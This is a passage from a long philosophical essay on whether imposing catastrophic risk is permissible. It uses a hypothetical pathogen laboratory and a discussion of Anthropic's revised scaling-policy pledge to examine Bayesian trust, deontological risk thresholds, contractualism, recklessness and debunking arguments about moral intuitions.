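or 55,000 expected deaths, which is more than the 50,000 lives that the programme would save. The balance tips once the chance of carelessness passes about 44%. She can therefore turn against the laboratory because of the directors' character without learning anything new about the pathogen and without applying any moral rule.

The size of the change should depend on how much more often careless directors do such things than careful ones. To raise her estimate from 20% to 50%, the evidence has to be four times as likely if the directors are careless as if they are careful. Hiding a leak could easily meet that standard, but requesting a marble table probably could not, because plenty of vain people are careful about safety. If careless directors were one and a half times as likely as careful ones to want the table, the chance of carelessness would rise only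 to about 27%, and the risk to about 0.35%.

The vice also has to be one that causes accidents. A selfish director has good reason to prevent a pandemic that could kill him and his family. He becomes dangerous if he can save money or win a promotion by skipping precautions, while almost all the risk falls on other people. Cruelty to animals may reveal a lack of empathy, but it is weak evidence of whether someone inspects a lab's seals.

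Anger makes it easy to count the same evidence twice. Suppose the observer hears about the hidden leak and correctly raises the chance of carelessness from 20% to 50%. Then she notices how furious she is with the directors, and feels that people who provoke such fury must be dangerous. If she gives this feeling as much weight as the leak itself, she will reach 80%. The risk then seems to be 0.82%, or 82,000 expected deaths, although she has learned only one fact. Her anger about the leak adds no evidence beyond the leak itself, but a feeling can sometimes be evidence in its own right, for instance if she meets a director and feels uneasy because he keeps avoiding her questions.

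Trusting a laboratory because its scientists mean well is the opposite error. Kind people can be disorganised or overconfident, and scientists who sincerely want to prevent a pandemic can still leave a faulty seal unrepaired. Staff at GM used the term "GM nod" for meetings in which everyone agreed that a safety measure was a good idea but nobody intended to carry it out. An outsider at one of those meetings could have formed a high opinion of the staff's values without realising that nobody planned to act.

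### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic is an AI company that warns about the dangers of advanced AI while building it. Its Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the precautions it intends to take as its models become more capable. In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, presumably because pausing would do little good if other companies carried on.

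Critics had already accused Anthropic of weakening earlier versions of the policy without clearly admitting it, for example by removing a commitment to plan for pauses. They also complained that the company had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities after at least two early investors came to believe it had promised not to. Some employees replied that Anthropic had never explicitly committed to this. People who believe Anthropic broke its word before are likely to see the dropped pledge as part of a pattern.

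The revision is direct evidence about whether Anthropic will pause, and this inference doesn't require a theory of the company's character. A company that says it may continue development without a lead is more likely to do so than one that has promised to stop. The revision did not rule out every pause. On 31 August, Anthropic reported that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks, though that is far less than a halt to development.

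It is harder to say how far the revision should reduce trust in Anthropic's other promises. One critic sensibly argued that the chief executive's goodness as a person matters less than how far people can rely on his assurances. Regulators and prospective employees need to know how reliable those assurances are. An unreliable company would quickly drop an inconvenient pledge, but a reliable one might also drop a pledge it had come to think was useless or harmful. It also matters whether the company announced the change openly or hoped nobody would notice.

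Suppose unreliable companies were twice as likely as reliable ones to drop such a pledge. Someone who had thought there was a 20% chance that Anthropic was unreliable should then raise that estimate to about 33%. That is a substantial loss of trust, but much less than many people feel when they think someone has betrayed them. A critic already suspicious because of earlier changes would start and end with higher figures.

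The broken pledge is not evidence about how dangerous advanced AI would be in a careful company's hands. A critic who raises his estimate of that danger because he feels betrayed is making the same mistake the neighbour made about the laboratory. Supporters make the admirer's mistake if they assume that the staff's sincere worry about AI will make Anthropic safe without the pledge.

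## What duties and virtues imply about imposing catastrophic risk

The priest who turns down the laboratory thinks that nobody may gamble with the lives of millions without their consent. Arguments about such rules usually assume that people know what their acts will do. In the footbridge dilemma, pushing the man is certain to kill him. But the laboratory has a 999 in 1,000 chance of never causing a disaster, and philosophers have found it hard to say what a rule against killing implies when an act only risks killing people. If the best version of the priest's rule permits the laboratory, or also forbids things he thinks are fine, he has a reason to doubt his verdict even if he rejects consequentialism.

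### Forbidding any chance of killing

The simplest way for an absolutist to extend the rule against killing to risk is to forbid every act that might kill someone. But that would forbid driving a friend to the airport, because the driver might hit a pedestrian, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* points out. Limiting the rule to risks that threaten millions of people doesn't solve the problem, because a passenger who boards a plane with a cough has a minuscule chance of carrying a new virus to another continent and starting a pandemic.

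An absolutist could instead apply the rule only when death is certain. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, replies that the rule would then hardly ever apply, because almost nothing is certain. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, notes that even a man who points a gun at someone's head and pulls the trigger may have forgotten to load it.

Another option is to forbid only intended killing. This would permit the driver's trip to the airport, since she does not intend to hit anyone. Huemer doubts that it solves the general problem, because a soldier who shoots someone on purpose may still be unsure whether his target is an innocent civilian. It also doesn't help the priest, because the victims of a leak would die as a side effect.

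### A limit on the probability

A more promising rule is that an act is wrong if its chance of killing an innocent person is 0.1% or more. The laboratory's risk of 1 in 1,000 is exactly 0.1%, so this rule forbids it. If a better air filter reduced the risk to 1 in 1,001, the rule would permit it. It is hard to see why such a tiny change should matter so much, or why the limit should be 0.1% rather than 0.2%.

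A limit also gives strange results when risks add up. *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty* (Smith and Jackson, 2006) describes two skiers who are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people. A marksman can save each group only by shooting the skier above it. He believes he may kill a skier who is doing this deliberately but must never kill one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose his limit is a 1% chance of killing an innocent person, and each skier has a 0.9% chance of being innocent. He may then shoot either skier, but if he shoots both, the chance that at least one is innocent is about 1.8%, which is over the limit. He could count each shot separately, but then he would be allowed to shoot both skiers with two bullets and not with one, and the number of bullets surely can't make that difference.

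The same thing happens with laboratories. Suppose a government has a 1% limit and is considering ten research programmes. Each has a 0.9% chance of causing a deadly leak, independently of the others, and would do enough good to be worth approving if it stays under the limit. The chance of at least one leak is

1 − 0.991¹⁰ ≈ 0.086,

or 8.6%. If the minister considers the programmes one at a time, she will approve all ten. If she puts them in a single bill, she will have to reject it, although the buildings and the pathogens are the same. A company with one programme that carries a risk of 8.6% could also get it approved by splitting it into ten.

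The minister might apply the limit to the total instead. Huemer objects that this would rule out any system of criminal justice, because a country that holds millions of trials will almost certainly punish somebody innocent, however careful each jury is. It is also unclear whose risks belong in the total. If each jury counted only its own past verdicts, a jury that had already convicted a possibly innocent man would need stronger evidence in its next trial than a new jury would.

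The objection is weaker for laboratories than for juries. A regulator could sensibly decide how much pandemic risk a country will accept each year and divide it among the laboratories that apply. But she would have to justify the total and choose among the laboratories by comparing their benefits, and an absolutist wants a rule that makes such comparisons unnecessary.

David Enoch and two colleagues suggested applying the limit to each possible victim separately. The marksman may then shoot both skiers, because neither of them faces more than a 0.9% chance of dying innocent. This version would easily permit the laboratory. If the danger is spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's risk of dying in the disaster is

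1/1,000 × 10,000,000/8,000,000,000 = 1/800,000.

Huemer shows that a limit on the risk imposed on each person can favour much worse acts. He imagines a soldier who can end a war either by shooting one man, who has a 10.1% chance of being an innocent civilian, or by letting a computer pick one of ten cities at random and then destroying that city with a nuclear missile. Each city has a million innocent inhabitants, so each inhabitant has a 10% chance of dying. If the limit is 10%, the soldier has to launch the missile, because only the shooting exceeds the limit.

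A limit of 1 in 1,000 per person would be just as bad at regulating catastrophic technology. It would forbid a reactor that exposed one unwilling guard to a 1 in 900 chance of death, but allow a programme with a 1 in 1,100 chance of killing everybody on Earth, provided the programme did enough good.

### Giving the constraint a weight

Huemer's own solution is to give up absolute constraints. If a reason against killing has some finite weight, then a 1% chance of killing gives a reason with 1% of that weight. A simple rule of this kind allows a risky act only if

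expected benefit > *w* × expected harm,

where *w* says how much worse it is to cause a death than to fail to prevent one. A consequentialist who counts lives sets *w* at 1. The laboratory saves five lives for every expected death, so anyone who sets *w* above 5 will reject it without making any mistake about the probability.

Under this rule, the minister gets the same answer whether she considers identical laboratories separately or together. Ten of them would cause 100,000 expected deaths and save 500,000 people, so the ratio is still 5 to 1.

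Suppose someone thinks it is wrong to kill one innocent person unless doing so saves at least 1,000 others. A natural way to represent her view is to set *w* at 1,000, in which case the laboratory would have to save more than 10 million people. On the trip to the airport, the same weight means that a driver with a 1 in 50 million chance of killing a pedestrian has to treat it as a 1 in 50,000 chance. At $9 million per life, roughly the figure American regulators have used, the ride would have to be worth at least $180, and most lifts to the airport are worth less than that. With a weight of 5, it would have to be worth only 90 cents.

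So a weight that seems right for deliberate killing is far too large for everyday risks. Deontologists can reply that killing somebody on purpose is much worse than exposing him to a small chance of an accident. This is plausible, and it suggests using a lower weight for accidents. But to judge the laboratory, they need to know whether that weight should be above or below 5, and the reply doesn't establish this.

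Some philosophers have tried to keep an absolute constraint while allowing small risks by capping the value of good results. Suppose saving lives can never be worth more than 100 points, however many people are saved, while killing an innocent person counts as minus 1,000 points. Then nobody may ever knowingly kill one person to save others, but it can be right to take a risk of up to 10% of killing someone if enough lives are at stake.

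Whether this method permits the laboratory's programme depends on how it counts victims. If a leak that kills 10 million people counts as a single violation of the rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of it carries an expected penalty of only 1 point, which the programme's benefits could easily outweigh. If each death counts as a separate violation, the expected penalty is 10 million points, and no benefit could justify the programme. The second way of counting is closer to what the priest believes, and it seems right that killing more people is worse. But it also forbids a passenger with a cough to board a plane if she has even a 1 in 10 million chance of starting a pandemic that kills 10 million people, because the expected penalty would be 1,000 points.

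*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro, 2024) considers these problems because engineers might want to give AI systems deontological rules. It cites the philosopher Mitch Barrington's list of what a good theory should do. The theory should forbid acts that are likely enough to violate a duty, whatever their consequences, but let good consequences justify small enough risks of a violation. It should also take small probabilities seriously and require people to choose the less severe violation when they can't avoid one. According to D'Alessandro, no theory has yet won wide acceptance or avoided every problem case.

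### What each person could reasonably reject

Contractualism is a deontological theory that may suit risk better, because it is about what people can justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Each person may object only on her own behalf, and people can't add their objections together. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, describes a choice between saving Ann's life and preventing any number of other people from having mild headaches. Nobody with a headache has a complaint as strong as Ann's, so Ann should be saved even if a billion people would have headaches.

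Risk is a problem for contractualism too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on contractualism describes Bob, who benefits from cars all his life until a careful driver accidentally kills him. If we judge after the accident (*ex post*), Bob has a stronger complaint against driving than anybody would have against a ban. If we judge beforehand (*ex ante*), he probably thinks the convenience is worth a tiny risk of death. Scanlon used to favour the *ex post* view but changed his mind after reading an early version of Frick (2015), *Contractualism and social risk*, which defends the *ex ante* view.

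Frick imagines a virus that will kill a million children unless they all receive one of three vaccines.

| Vaccine | Result | Strongest complaint beforehand | Strongest complaint afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Every child survives with one leg paralysed | Certain paralysis of a leg | Paralysis of a leg |
| 2 | Each child has a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death | A 0.1% chance of death | Death |
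| 3 | 1,000 children, whose names we know, will die, and the rest stay healthy | Certain death | Death |

Someone who judges the choice by how it turns out has to choose Vaccine 1, because with either of the other vaccines at least one child is virtually certain to die. Frick thinks we should choose Vaccine 2. Suppose Ann is the only child, and that life with a paralysed leg scores 8 on a scale from 0 for death to 10 for full health. Vaccine 1 gives her 8 points, while Vaccine 2 gives her 0.999 × 10 = 9.99 on average. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose Vaccine 2. The same is true of every other child, so whatever happened, we could tell each of them that we had done what was best for her at the time.

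This argument also supports the laboratory, as long as everyone shares equally in its risks and benefits. Each of 8 billion people has a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying in the disaster and a 1 in 160,000 chance of being among the 50,000 people the vaccines save. The programme therefore reduces each person's risk of death by 1 in 200,000, so it is hard to see how anyone could reasonably object beforehand.

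Some philosophers, such as Lara Buchak, think that when we take risks on other people's behalf we should respect their own attitudes to risk. Even a very cautious person who cares only about her own survival would choose the laboratory, because it makes her less likely to die. The insurer's objection must therefore be about the chance that 10 million people die at once, not about what is good for each individual.

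Judging afterwards gives the priest less support than one might expect. If the pathogen escapes, each victim has a very strong complaint. But if the laboratory never opens, other people will die of diseases that its vaccines would have prevented, and their complaints are about death too. To forbid the programme, a contractualist would have to say that a person whom the laboratory kills has a stronger complaint than a person whom it fails to save. She would also have to decide how far to discount a complaint that probably nobody will ever have. In Frick's example a death from Vaccine 2 is practically certain, but there is only a 1 in 1,000 chance that the laboratory will kill anyone.

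The two points of view lead to clearly different verdicts if the programme brings only a small benefit to each person. Suppose the laboratory would save no lives but would cure the common cold. At $9 million per life, a 1 in 800,000 risk of death is valued at about $11, and many people would pay more than that never to have a cold again. For them, the programme is worth the risk when judged beforehand. But it is indefensible when judged after a leak, because nobody's cold can compare with a victim's death. Many people would also find it indefensible, although they accept similar trade-offs whenever they drive to the shops.

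### When people learn who is in danger

Frick's view depends heavily on what people know about who will be harmed. Rüger objects with a case in which a villain holds 26 hostages in glass boxes. A woman named Zeta is behind ordinary glass, and the other 25 are behind heavy glass. You must choose whether the villain shoots at Zeta's box, which will kill her, or at the other 25, which will disfigure the people inside and reduce their well-being from 10 to 9.5. If you do nothing, he will kill everyone. Contractualists would save Zeta, because her complaint is much stronger than anyone else's.

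Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so nobody knows who is behind the ordinary glass. If the villain shoots at that box, each hostage can expect 25/26 × 10, or about 9.62 points. If he shoots at the others, each can expect about 9.52. So Frick's view implies that you should let the person in the ordinary box die. Rüger can't see why painting the boxes should make it right to kill somebody, and it does seem strange.

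A laboratory could face the same problem. Suppose scientists discover that its pathogen would kill only the 10 million people who have a certain gene. Each carrier who takes a test learns that her risk is 1 in 1,000, while her chance of benefiting is still only 1 in 160,000. She can now reasonably reject the programme, though she couldn't before the test. The expected number of deaths hasn't changed, but the directors could have justified the programme more easily if nobody had looked for the gene. Frick allows people to go ahead without finding out who is in danger if the test would cost too much, but he could still insist on a cheap one.

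Common intuitions partly support Frick. The philosopher Frances Kamm asked whether a city may let its ambulances speed if this saves five patients for every pedestrian it kills. Many people think it may, but they don't think the city may forbid a driver from braking for a particular pedestrian, even if the delay would kill the five patients in the ambulance. It seems to matter that the driver can see her victim. This intuition might reflect an insight into what we owe to individuals, or a failure to feel much for people we can't see.

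Judging beforehand can also make a catastrophe seem less important than it is. Suppose a director could remove the laboratory's entire risk, but would certainly catch pneumonia doing so. Each member of the public has a complaint about a 1 in 800,000 chance of death. Unless death is at least 800,000 times as bad as pneumonia, the director's complaint is the strongest, and he may refuse, even though refusing means 10,000 expected deaths. The Stanford entry on contractualism discusses a similar case, in which one man can disarm a mine that is certain to injure one of a hundred workers.

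Francis (2024), in *Aggregating Small Risks of Serious Harms*, also rejects the most popular forms of judging beforehand and afterwards. Francis starts from the view that many fairly serious harms can outweigh one very serious harm, but that no number of trivial harms can. On this view, headaches still can't outweigh Ann's life, but we should sometimes act to prevent a small risk of serious harm to many people. That seems right in the case of the director with pneumonia.

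### Consent and fair exchange

The priest might accept the laboratory if the people at risk agreed to it. A town can vote on a reactor, although the people who lose the vote have not consented. For a pandemic risk, the directors would need permission from 8 billion people, including babies, who cannot give it, and a single refusal would stop the programme. A rule against endangering others without their actual consent would therefore ban almost all risks, including the drive to the airport. Fried reaches a similar conclusion about principles that forbid adding up harms and benefits. She thinks that such principles, if applied to ordinary risky behaviour, "would rule out all action."

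The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposed a less demanding standard in 2003, under which we may expose a person to a risk only as part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits her too. Other people may drive without asking Bob's permission for every journey, because he drives too and benefits from the whole arrangement.

It is harder to justify a risk to people who get nothing in return. The Stanford entry on contractualism gives the example of Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern technology and lives under a flight path. Falling debris from a plane kills him. Even before the accident, air travel exposed him to a small risk and gave him no benefit. Contractualists may answer that Jeb benefits from living in a society where people are free to pursue their own way of life, and that this freedom includes imposing small risks on each other.

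This answer works fairly well for planes but badly for the laboratory. Suppose that only the richest billion people will get its vaccines. Each of them has a 1 in 20,000 chance of being saved, while the other 7 billion each have a 1 in 800,000 chance of dying and no chance of benefiting. The programme still saves a net 40,000 lives. But the 7 billion can reasonably object, and it would be odd to reply that they too are free to run laboratories that might start a pandemic, since hardly any of them could ever do so. Someone who feels indignant about the programme has noticed a real unfairness, as Sabine Roeser's account of moral emotions would suggest.

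Compensation can sometimes make an unequal risk fair, for instance if an airline pays Jeb's family. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that contractualists who judge beforehand can't explain why society owes anything to the victims of useful but risky practices. If the practice was a good bargain for Bob when he accepted it, he seems to have no complaint when it harms him. That counts against judging beforehand, since most people think Bob's family should get something. But compensation could do little to justify the laboratory. Compensating for 10 million deaths at $9 million each would cost $90 trillion, which no laboratory could pay, and the dead wouldn't receive any of it.

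A risk of human extinction changes the contractualist argument again. If a programme has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everybody, each person has a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from it. Nobody would survive, so everyone knows in advance who the victims would be. The two points of view are therefore much closer, and anyone could reasonably reject the programme if it offers each person only a 1 in 160,000 chance of being saved.

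But contractualists have trouble explaining why extinction would be worse than the deaths of the people now alive. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later will never exist, so none of them can reject the principle that allowed it. The Stanford entry treats this as an open problem, since contractualism then seems to let the present generation ignore extinction and devote all its resources to its own needs. D'Alessandro cites Elizabeth Finneron-Burns, who found no obvious contractualist objection to extinction if everyone chose it freely. A consequentialist who counts future lives would say this view leaves out most of the loss.

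### Recklessness and hubris

People also condemn the character of those who create dangers. A careless or arrogant director may be more likely to cause an accident, but many people would say he acts badly even if no accident happens.

The philosopher Frank Jackson described a doctor called Jill whose patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will relieve it but not cure it completely. One of drugs B and C will cure it, while the other will kill the patient, and Jill can't tell which is which. She should prescribe drug A. If she prescribes B and the patient recovers, she has given him the best possible treatment, but we would still blame her for risking his life.

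Jill would be reckless for caring too little about the danger to her patient. So recklessness depends on how someone treats a risk as well as on how large it is. Suppose two laboratories have the same 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. One director has paid outsiders to look for faults and would stop work if they found a serious one, while the other has never opened the safety report. Only the second director is reckless, even if both laboratories run for fifty years without a leak.

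On some deontological views, the second director also wrongs the public by treating their lives as unimportant. The Stanford entry on uncertainty explains that standard decision theory can't easily represent this kind of wrong. The theory gives each outcome a value that doesn't depend on what else might have happened, so a year without a leak is equally good whether the director was careful or lucky.

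Hubris is exaggerated confidence in one's own ability to control a danger. Unlike recklessness, it is partly a factual mistake, so we can check for it. If the directors called fifty safety devices 99% reliable for the coming year and five failed, they were almost certainly overconfident. The neighbour who thinks the directors are arrogant has not checked their predictions in this way. He could be right and still have no reason to put the risk at 1 in 50 rather than 1 in 500.

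These vices bear more on who should run a dangerous programme than on whether anyone should. If a careful director could run the laboratory at the same risk, the obvious response to a reckless director is to replace him. And if the programme is wrong because of what it does to the people it endangers, it is wrong however conscientious the director is.

It is also hard to judge from virtue alone how large a risk is acceptable. Too much caution can be a fault. A director who gives up a programme that would save 40,000 people, only because he fears for his reputation, seems timid rather than prudent. One who risks other people's lives can't claim to be brave, because he isn't the one in danger. But we can't tell from either judgement whether a 1 in 1,000 risk is acceptable. D'Alessandro notes that no widely accepted version of virtue ethics makes clear predictions about safety.

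### Harm avoidance and paralysis

Many deontologists think it is worse to harm people than to fail to benefit them, and worse to cause harm than to allow it. In 2021 the philosophers Andreas Mogensen and William MacAskill argued that these two principles together imply that we should do almost nothing.

Suppose a man drives to the supermarket and slightly delays some other drivers. Some of them will conceive children at a different moment as a result, so different children will be born. These children and their descendants will affect many other people. Because the man helped bring the children and their descendants into existence, he is one of the causes of everything they suffer and every harm they do. He is also a cause of the good in their lives, but there is no reason to expect the good to be vastly greater than the harm.

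Suppose his trip will eventually cause ten deaths and prevent ten others. A consequentialist would say that these balance out. With a weight of 5 on causing harm, the ten deaths he causes count as 50, so he must not go. If he stays at home, people will still die, but he will only have allowed their deaths. The same reasoning applies to nearly everything else he might do. As D'Alessandro explains, Mogensen and MacAskill wanted deontologists either to revise their principles or to accept that they should devote themselves to improving the distant future. They did not intend to persuade anyone to do nothing.

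D'Alessandro points out that a strong preference for avoiding harm can make extinction look attractive. A new child will have both pleasures and pains. If harms count five times as much as benefits, her parents should not have her unless the good in her life will be more than five times as great as the bad, which few parents could guarantee. If nobody met this standard, everyone would have to stop having children, and humanity would die out. Someone who rejects the laboratory because he gives harm a weight of 5 or more probably doesn't want to accept this conclusion. He could lower the weight, but the closer it gets to 1, the more his view will resemble consequentialism.

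Charlotte Unruh offered a better answer in 2023, which D'Alessandro endorses. She thinks that causing harm is worse than allowing it only if the act, judged beforehand, increases somebody's risk of harm. The man who drives to the supermarket will change who dies in the distant future. But apart from the small danger on the road, his trip is as likely to save any particular person as to kill them, so it doesn't increase anyone's risk. The special weight against causing harm therefore doesn't apply to these distant effects, and he may make the trip.

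Unruh's answer may also permit the laboratory. If everyone shares in its benefits, nobody's overall risk of death goes up, so the special weight might not apply there either. The comparison would then be between 50,000 lives and 10,000, which strongly favours the programme. A deontologist could reply that the directors create a new danger and can't offset it by removing a different one, just as a surgeon who has saved ten patients may not kill the eleventh. But the deontologist then needs to explain why the shopper may offset the deaths he causes with the ones he prevents. One possible explanation is that the shopper can't foresee any of those deaths, while the directors know exactly what might escape from their building.

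If only the richest billion people get the vaccines, Unruh's answer doesn't defend the directors. They would be raising the risk of death for 7 billion people, so any special weight against causing harm would apply in full.

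## Whether the origin of an intuition discredits it

Philosophers who defend a rule against killing or endangering people usually test it on cases such as the footbridge, the hostages in glass boxes and the speeding ambulance. If a version of the rule gives an answer that feels wrong, they revise or reject it. This method works only if such feelings are some guide to what is right. Some psychologists and philosophers think research on where the feelings come from gives reason to distrust them.

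### The argument in steps

A debunking argument tries to show that a belief lacks support because the process that produced it does not track the truth. The psychologist Joshua Greene gives an example in his reply to a critic, *Notes on “The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience” by Selim Berker* (2010). Nick and Danielle, who are half-siblings, met as adults and fell in love. Suppose he has had a vasectomy and she has had her tubes tied. Many people still find the relationship repulsive. But if humans evolved this repulsion because inbreeding causes genetic disease, and this couple will not have children, the feeling is poor evidence that they are doing wrong. Greene admits there could be another reason to condemn them.

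Peter Singer in 2005 and Greene in 2008 argued against constraints in a similar way. Berker (2009), in *The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience*, reconstructs what he considers their best argument, which goes roughly like this:

1. When people judge that an act is wrong despite its good results, a fast emotional response produces the judgement.
2. That response depends on whether someone does harm in an "up close and personal" way, such as by pushing a man off a bridge.
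3. Whether harm is up close and personal makes no moral difference.
4. So the response depends on something morally irrelevant, and the judgement lacks support.
5. Judgements in favour of the best result come from reasoning that ignores such features, so they keep their support.

Singer and Greene explain the emotional response by evolution. For most of human history, people could only hurt each other at close range, for instance by hitting, strangling or clubbing, so they evolved an alarmed reaction to that kind of violence. Pulling a switch does not trigger it. Singer sees no moral difference between killing someone by a method that was available a million years ago and killing them by one invented recently.

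This would be a serious problem for the priest if his objection to the laboratory came from the same alarm. But the directors would not push or hit anyone, and on Greene's own account, such an impersonal danger should not set off the alarm, so people should be able to weigh harms against benefits. Either something else produces the priest's judgement, or Greene's theory of such judgements is incomplete. In both cases, experiments about pushing would not be enough to discredit him.

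### Trolleys and brain scans

Greene and his colleagues first tested the theory in 2001 with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which estimates activity in different parts of the brain from the flow of oxygenated blood. Participants answered dozens of questions while in the scanner. Some were "personal" dilemmas like the footbridge, some were "impersonal" ones like diverting the trolley, and the rest had nothing to do with morality. Personal dilemmas increased activity in regions that researchers associate with emotion, and impersonal ones in regions associated with abstract reasoning. Each of the two experiments had only nine participants, but a larger study in 2004 gave similar results.

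The time people took to answer also seemed to support the theory. In personal dilemmas, participants took an average of 6.8 seconds to approve of the act and 5.0 seconds to reject it, as if those who approved had to overcome an emotion first. But almost everyone quickly said no in some of these dilemmas, such as whether an architect may push his unpleasant boss off a building, and this lowered the average time for rejecting an act. When Greene's team left such cases out, they found no reliable difference. Greene (2009) accepted that a reanalysis by McGuire and colleagues had "convincingly overturned" his interpretation of the response times, but maintained that several other studies supported the theory.

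One study found that a distracting task slowed judgements in favour of the best result but not judgements against it. Greene's theory also predicts that distraction will make people less likely to favour the best result, but Berker notes that it did not. In another study, patients with damage to a region involved in guilt and compassion were unusually willing to push the man. Critics replied that the same patients also had damage to a region that Greene associates with reasoning. Sunstein's *Is Deontology a Heuristic?* (2013) describes an experiment in which participants who first answered trick questions with tempting wrong answers were more likely than others to say that a submarine captain may shoot a dying crewman so that everyone else has enough oxygen.

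The brain regions do not divide neatly into emotional and rational ones. Greene's team found that activity in the posterior cingulate, a region linked to emotion, predicted approval of acts like pushing the man. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, reviews the six regions in Greene's emotional network and concludes that only one is associated solely with emotion. The dilemmas are also a problem, because when five moral philosophers classified 19 of the personal ones, a majority thought that only five offered a choice between a deontological and a consequentialist option.

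Better evidence came from a 2009 experiment without brain scans. Separate groups judged four versions of the footbridge dilemma, and Greene reports how many in each group found the act acceptable.

| How the man ends up on the track | Found it acceptable |
|---|---|
| Someone pushes him by hand | 31% |
| Someone pushes him with a pole | 33% |
| Someone beside him opens a trapdoor with a switch | 59% |
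| Someone further away opens the trapdoor with a switch | 63% |

Touching the man and standing close to him seem to make little difference to people's judgements. Using muscular force on him, which Greene calls "personal force", matters much more. This result held after Greene's team asked participants what they expected to happen and adjusted for any doubt that pushing him would stop the trolley.

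Pushing affects people's judgements, but it can't explain all of their opposition, because 69% rejected pushing the man by hand and 37% still rejected opening the trapdoor from a distance. On these figures, personal force accounts for slightly less than half of the refusals. Some of the remaining objectors may dislike using the man's body to save the others, which many deontologists consider wrong. The same experiments showed that whether the man is used in this way also affects people's answers. Greene thinks this distinction is another by-product of how the brain represents actions, but deontologists are much less likely to give it up than the distinction between a push and a switch.

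### The moral premise

Berker's main objection is that facts about the brain are irrelevant to Singer and Greene's argument. To discredit people's refusal to push the man, they have to assume that pushing makes no moral difference. No brain scan could show that, so they are relying on a moral intuition of their own. If the assumption is true, people who give weight to pushing are mistaken even if they do so after an hour of calm reasoning, so it doesn't matter whether their response is emotional or how it evolved.

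Greene agrees that he needs a moral premise, but he denies that this makes the science useless. He compares his argument with research showing that a defendant's race affects jury decisions in capital cases. That research shows that some verdicts are unfair only when combined with the premise that race ought to be irrelevant, which nearly everybody accepts. Greene seems right that the science is useful, because few people who refuse to push the man would give the use of muscles as their reason, and they could easily have missed its influence without an experiment.

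The comparison works only for features that all sides consider irrelevant. People object to the laboratory because nobody asked the public, or because some of those at risk will get no vaccines. A critic can't assume that consent is irrelevant, as he can with muscular force, because he and the priest disagree about whether it is. If he has a good argument that consent doesn't matter, he can use it against the priest without a theory about where the priest's feelings come from.

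Berker adds that deontologists can make the same complaint about consequentialists. They can say that a process that only counts lives fails to respond to something important, such as the fact that the lives belong to separate people. Greene replies that consequentialists consciously base their judgements on the number of deaths, so the difference between pushing someone and pulling a switch doesn't sway them. That answers the charge that irrelevant features influence them, but not the charge that they overlook relevant ones.

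### Whether the argument spreads

The philosopher Guy Kahane argued in 2011 that evolutionary debunking arguments are hard to confine to their intended targets. For example, consequentialists believe that suffering is bad, and evolution can explain that belief well, because animals that hated injury tended to live longer. If an evolutionary origin discredits a belief, consequentialists lose some of their own premises. An analyst who approves the laboratory because it saves 40,000 lives on balance has to believe that it is bad when people die, because otherwise she would have no reason to act on the calculation.

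Singer claimed that consequentialist intuitions do not seem to come from our evolutionary past. Berker finds this hard to believe, and points out that the human capacity for mathematics and science presumably has an evolutionary basis too. Singer's claim is more plausible for impartiality, the belief that a stranger's life matters just as much as the life of someone close to us. Evolution probably favoured people who cared most about their own children and allies, so it doesn't easily explain that belief. This might protect the consequentialist's impartiality, but not her belief that death and suffering are bad. Richard Joyce used a more careful evolutionary argument to conclude that all moral judgements are unjustified, which would include consequentialist ones.

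Sunstein is more sympathetic to the idea that constraints are rules of thumb for getting good results, but he does not say that psychology can prove it. He calls the psychological evidence "neither necessary nor sufficient", because only a moral argument could establish the claim. He imagines two new human species. Kantians are very emotional, reason poorly and believe in constraints, while Benthamites are excellent reasoners and thorough consequentialists. Suppose one Benthamite writes a powerful essay defending constraints. The others would have to judge the essay by its arguments, and the brains of the Kantians would have no bearing on whether it was right.

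Sunstein still thinks the research gives people good reason to slow down and examine their first reactions. He describes a study in which many people condemned a drug company for sharply raising the price of a cancer drug. Others, who read that the company had sold the rights to a smaller firm it knew would raise the price, were much more accepting. When people read both versions, the difference disappeared, apparently because they decided that involving a second company didn't matter.

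A government could use the same method to examine objections to a dangerous laboratory, by describing one that it runs itself and an identical one that it pays a contractor to run. If people object only to the first when they see the cases separately, but treat them alike when they see both, then their objection depended on who runs the laboratory, which they themselves consider irrelevant. Sunstein warns that second thoughts can be worse than first ones, so their revised opinion wouldn't necessarily be correct. But the test doesn't require anyone to accept consequentialism first.

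### What a bystander should hope for

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell argues against relying on intuitions about wrongness, but he doesn't appeal to brain scans or evolution. He suggests that people first ask what seems worth caring about. If a newspaper headline announced that the footbridge dilemma had happened in real life, he thinks a decent person who hadn't yet read the story would hope that the one man had died rather than the five, provided that nothing worse followed. If so, bystanders have reason to want other people to act as consequentialism recommends. Chappell concludes that either consequentialism is true or morality is regrettable, in which case we should work together to get around it.

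Deontologists can share the hope without permitting the act. A woman might be glad that a burglar stole her neighbour's gun on the night the neighbour meant to shoot himself, and still think the burglar had no right to take it. Chappell could accept this, because his conclusion is about which rules we should want other people to follow. He argues that people who don't yet know their own circumstances can generally expect to do better if others successfully follow utilitarian rules.

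In the laboratory case, that again depends on who gets the vaccines. If only the richest billion people do, the other 7 billion have good reason to hope the laboratory never opens. A completely impartial reader would still hope it does, since it saves 40,000 lives on balance. The 7 billion could answer that they never agreed to be that impartial about their own lives. So whether the argument persuades them depends on how far they should set aside their own interests, which is something deontologists and consequentialists already disagree about.

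### Problems nobody has practised on

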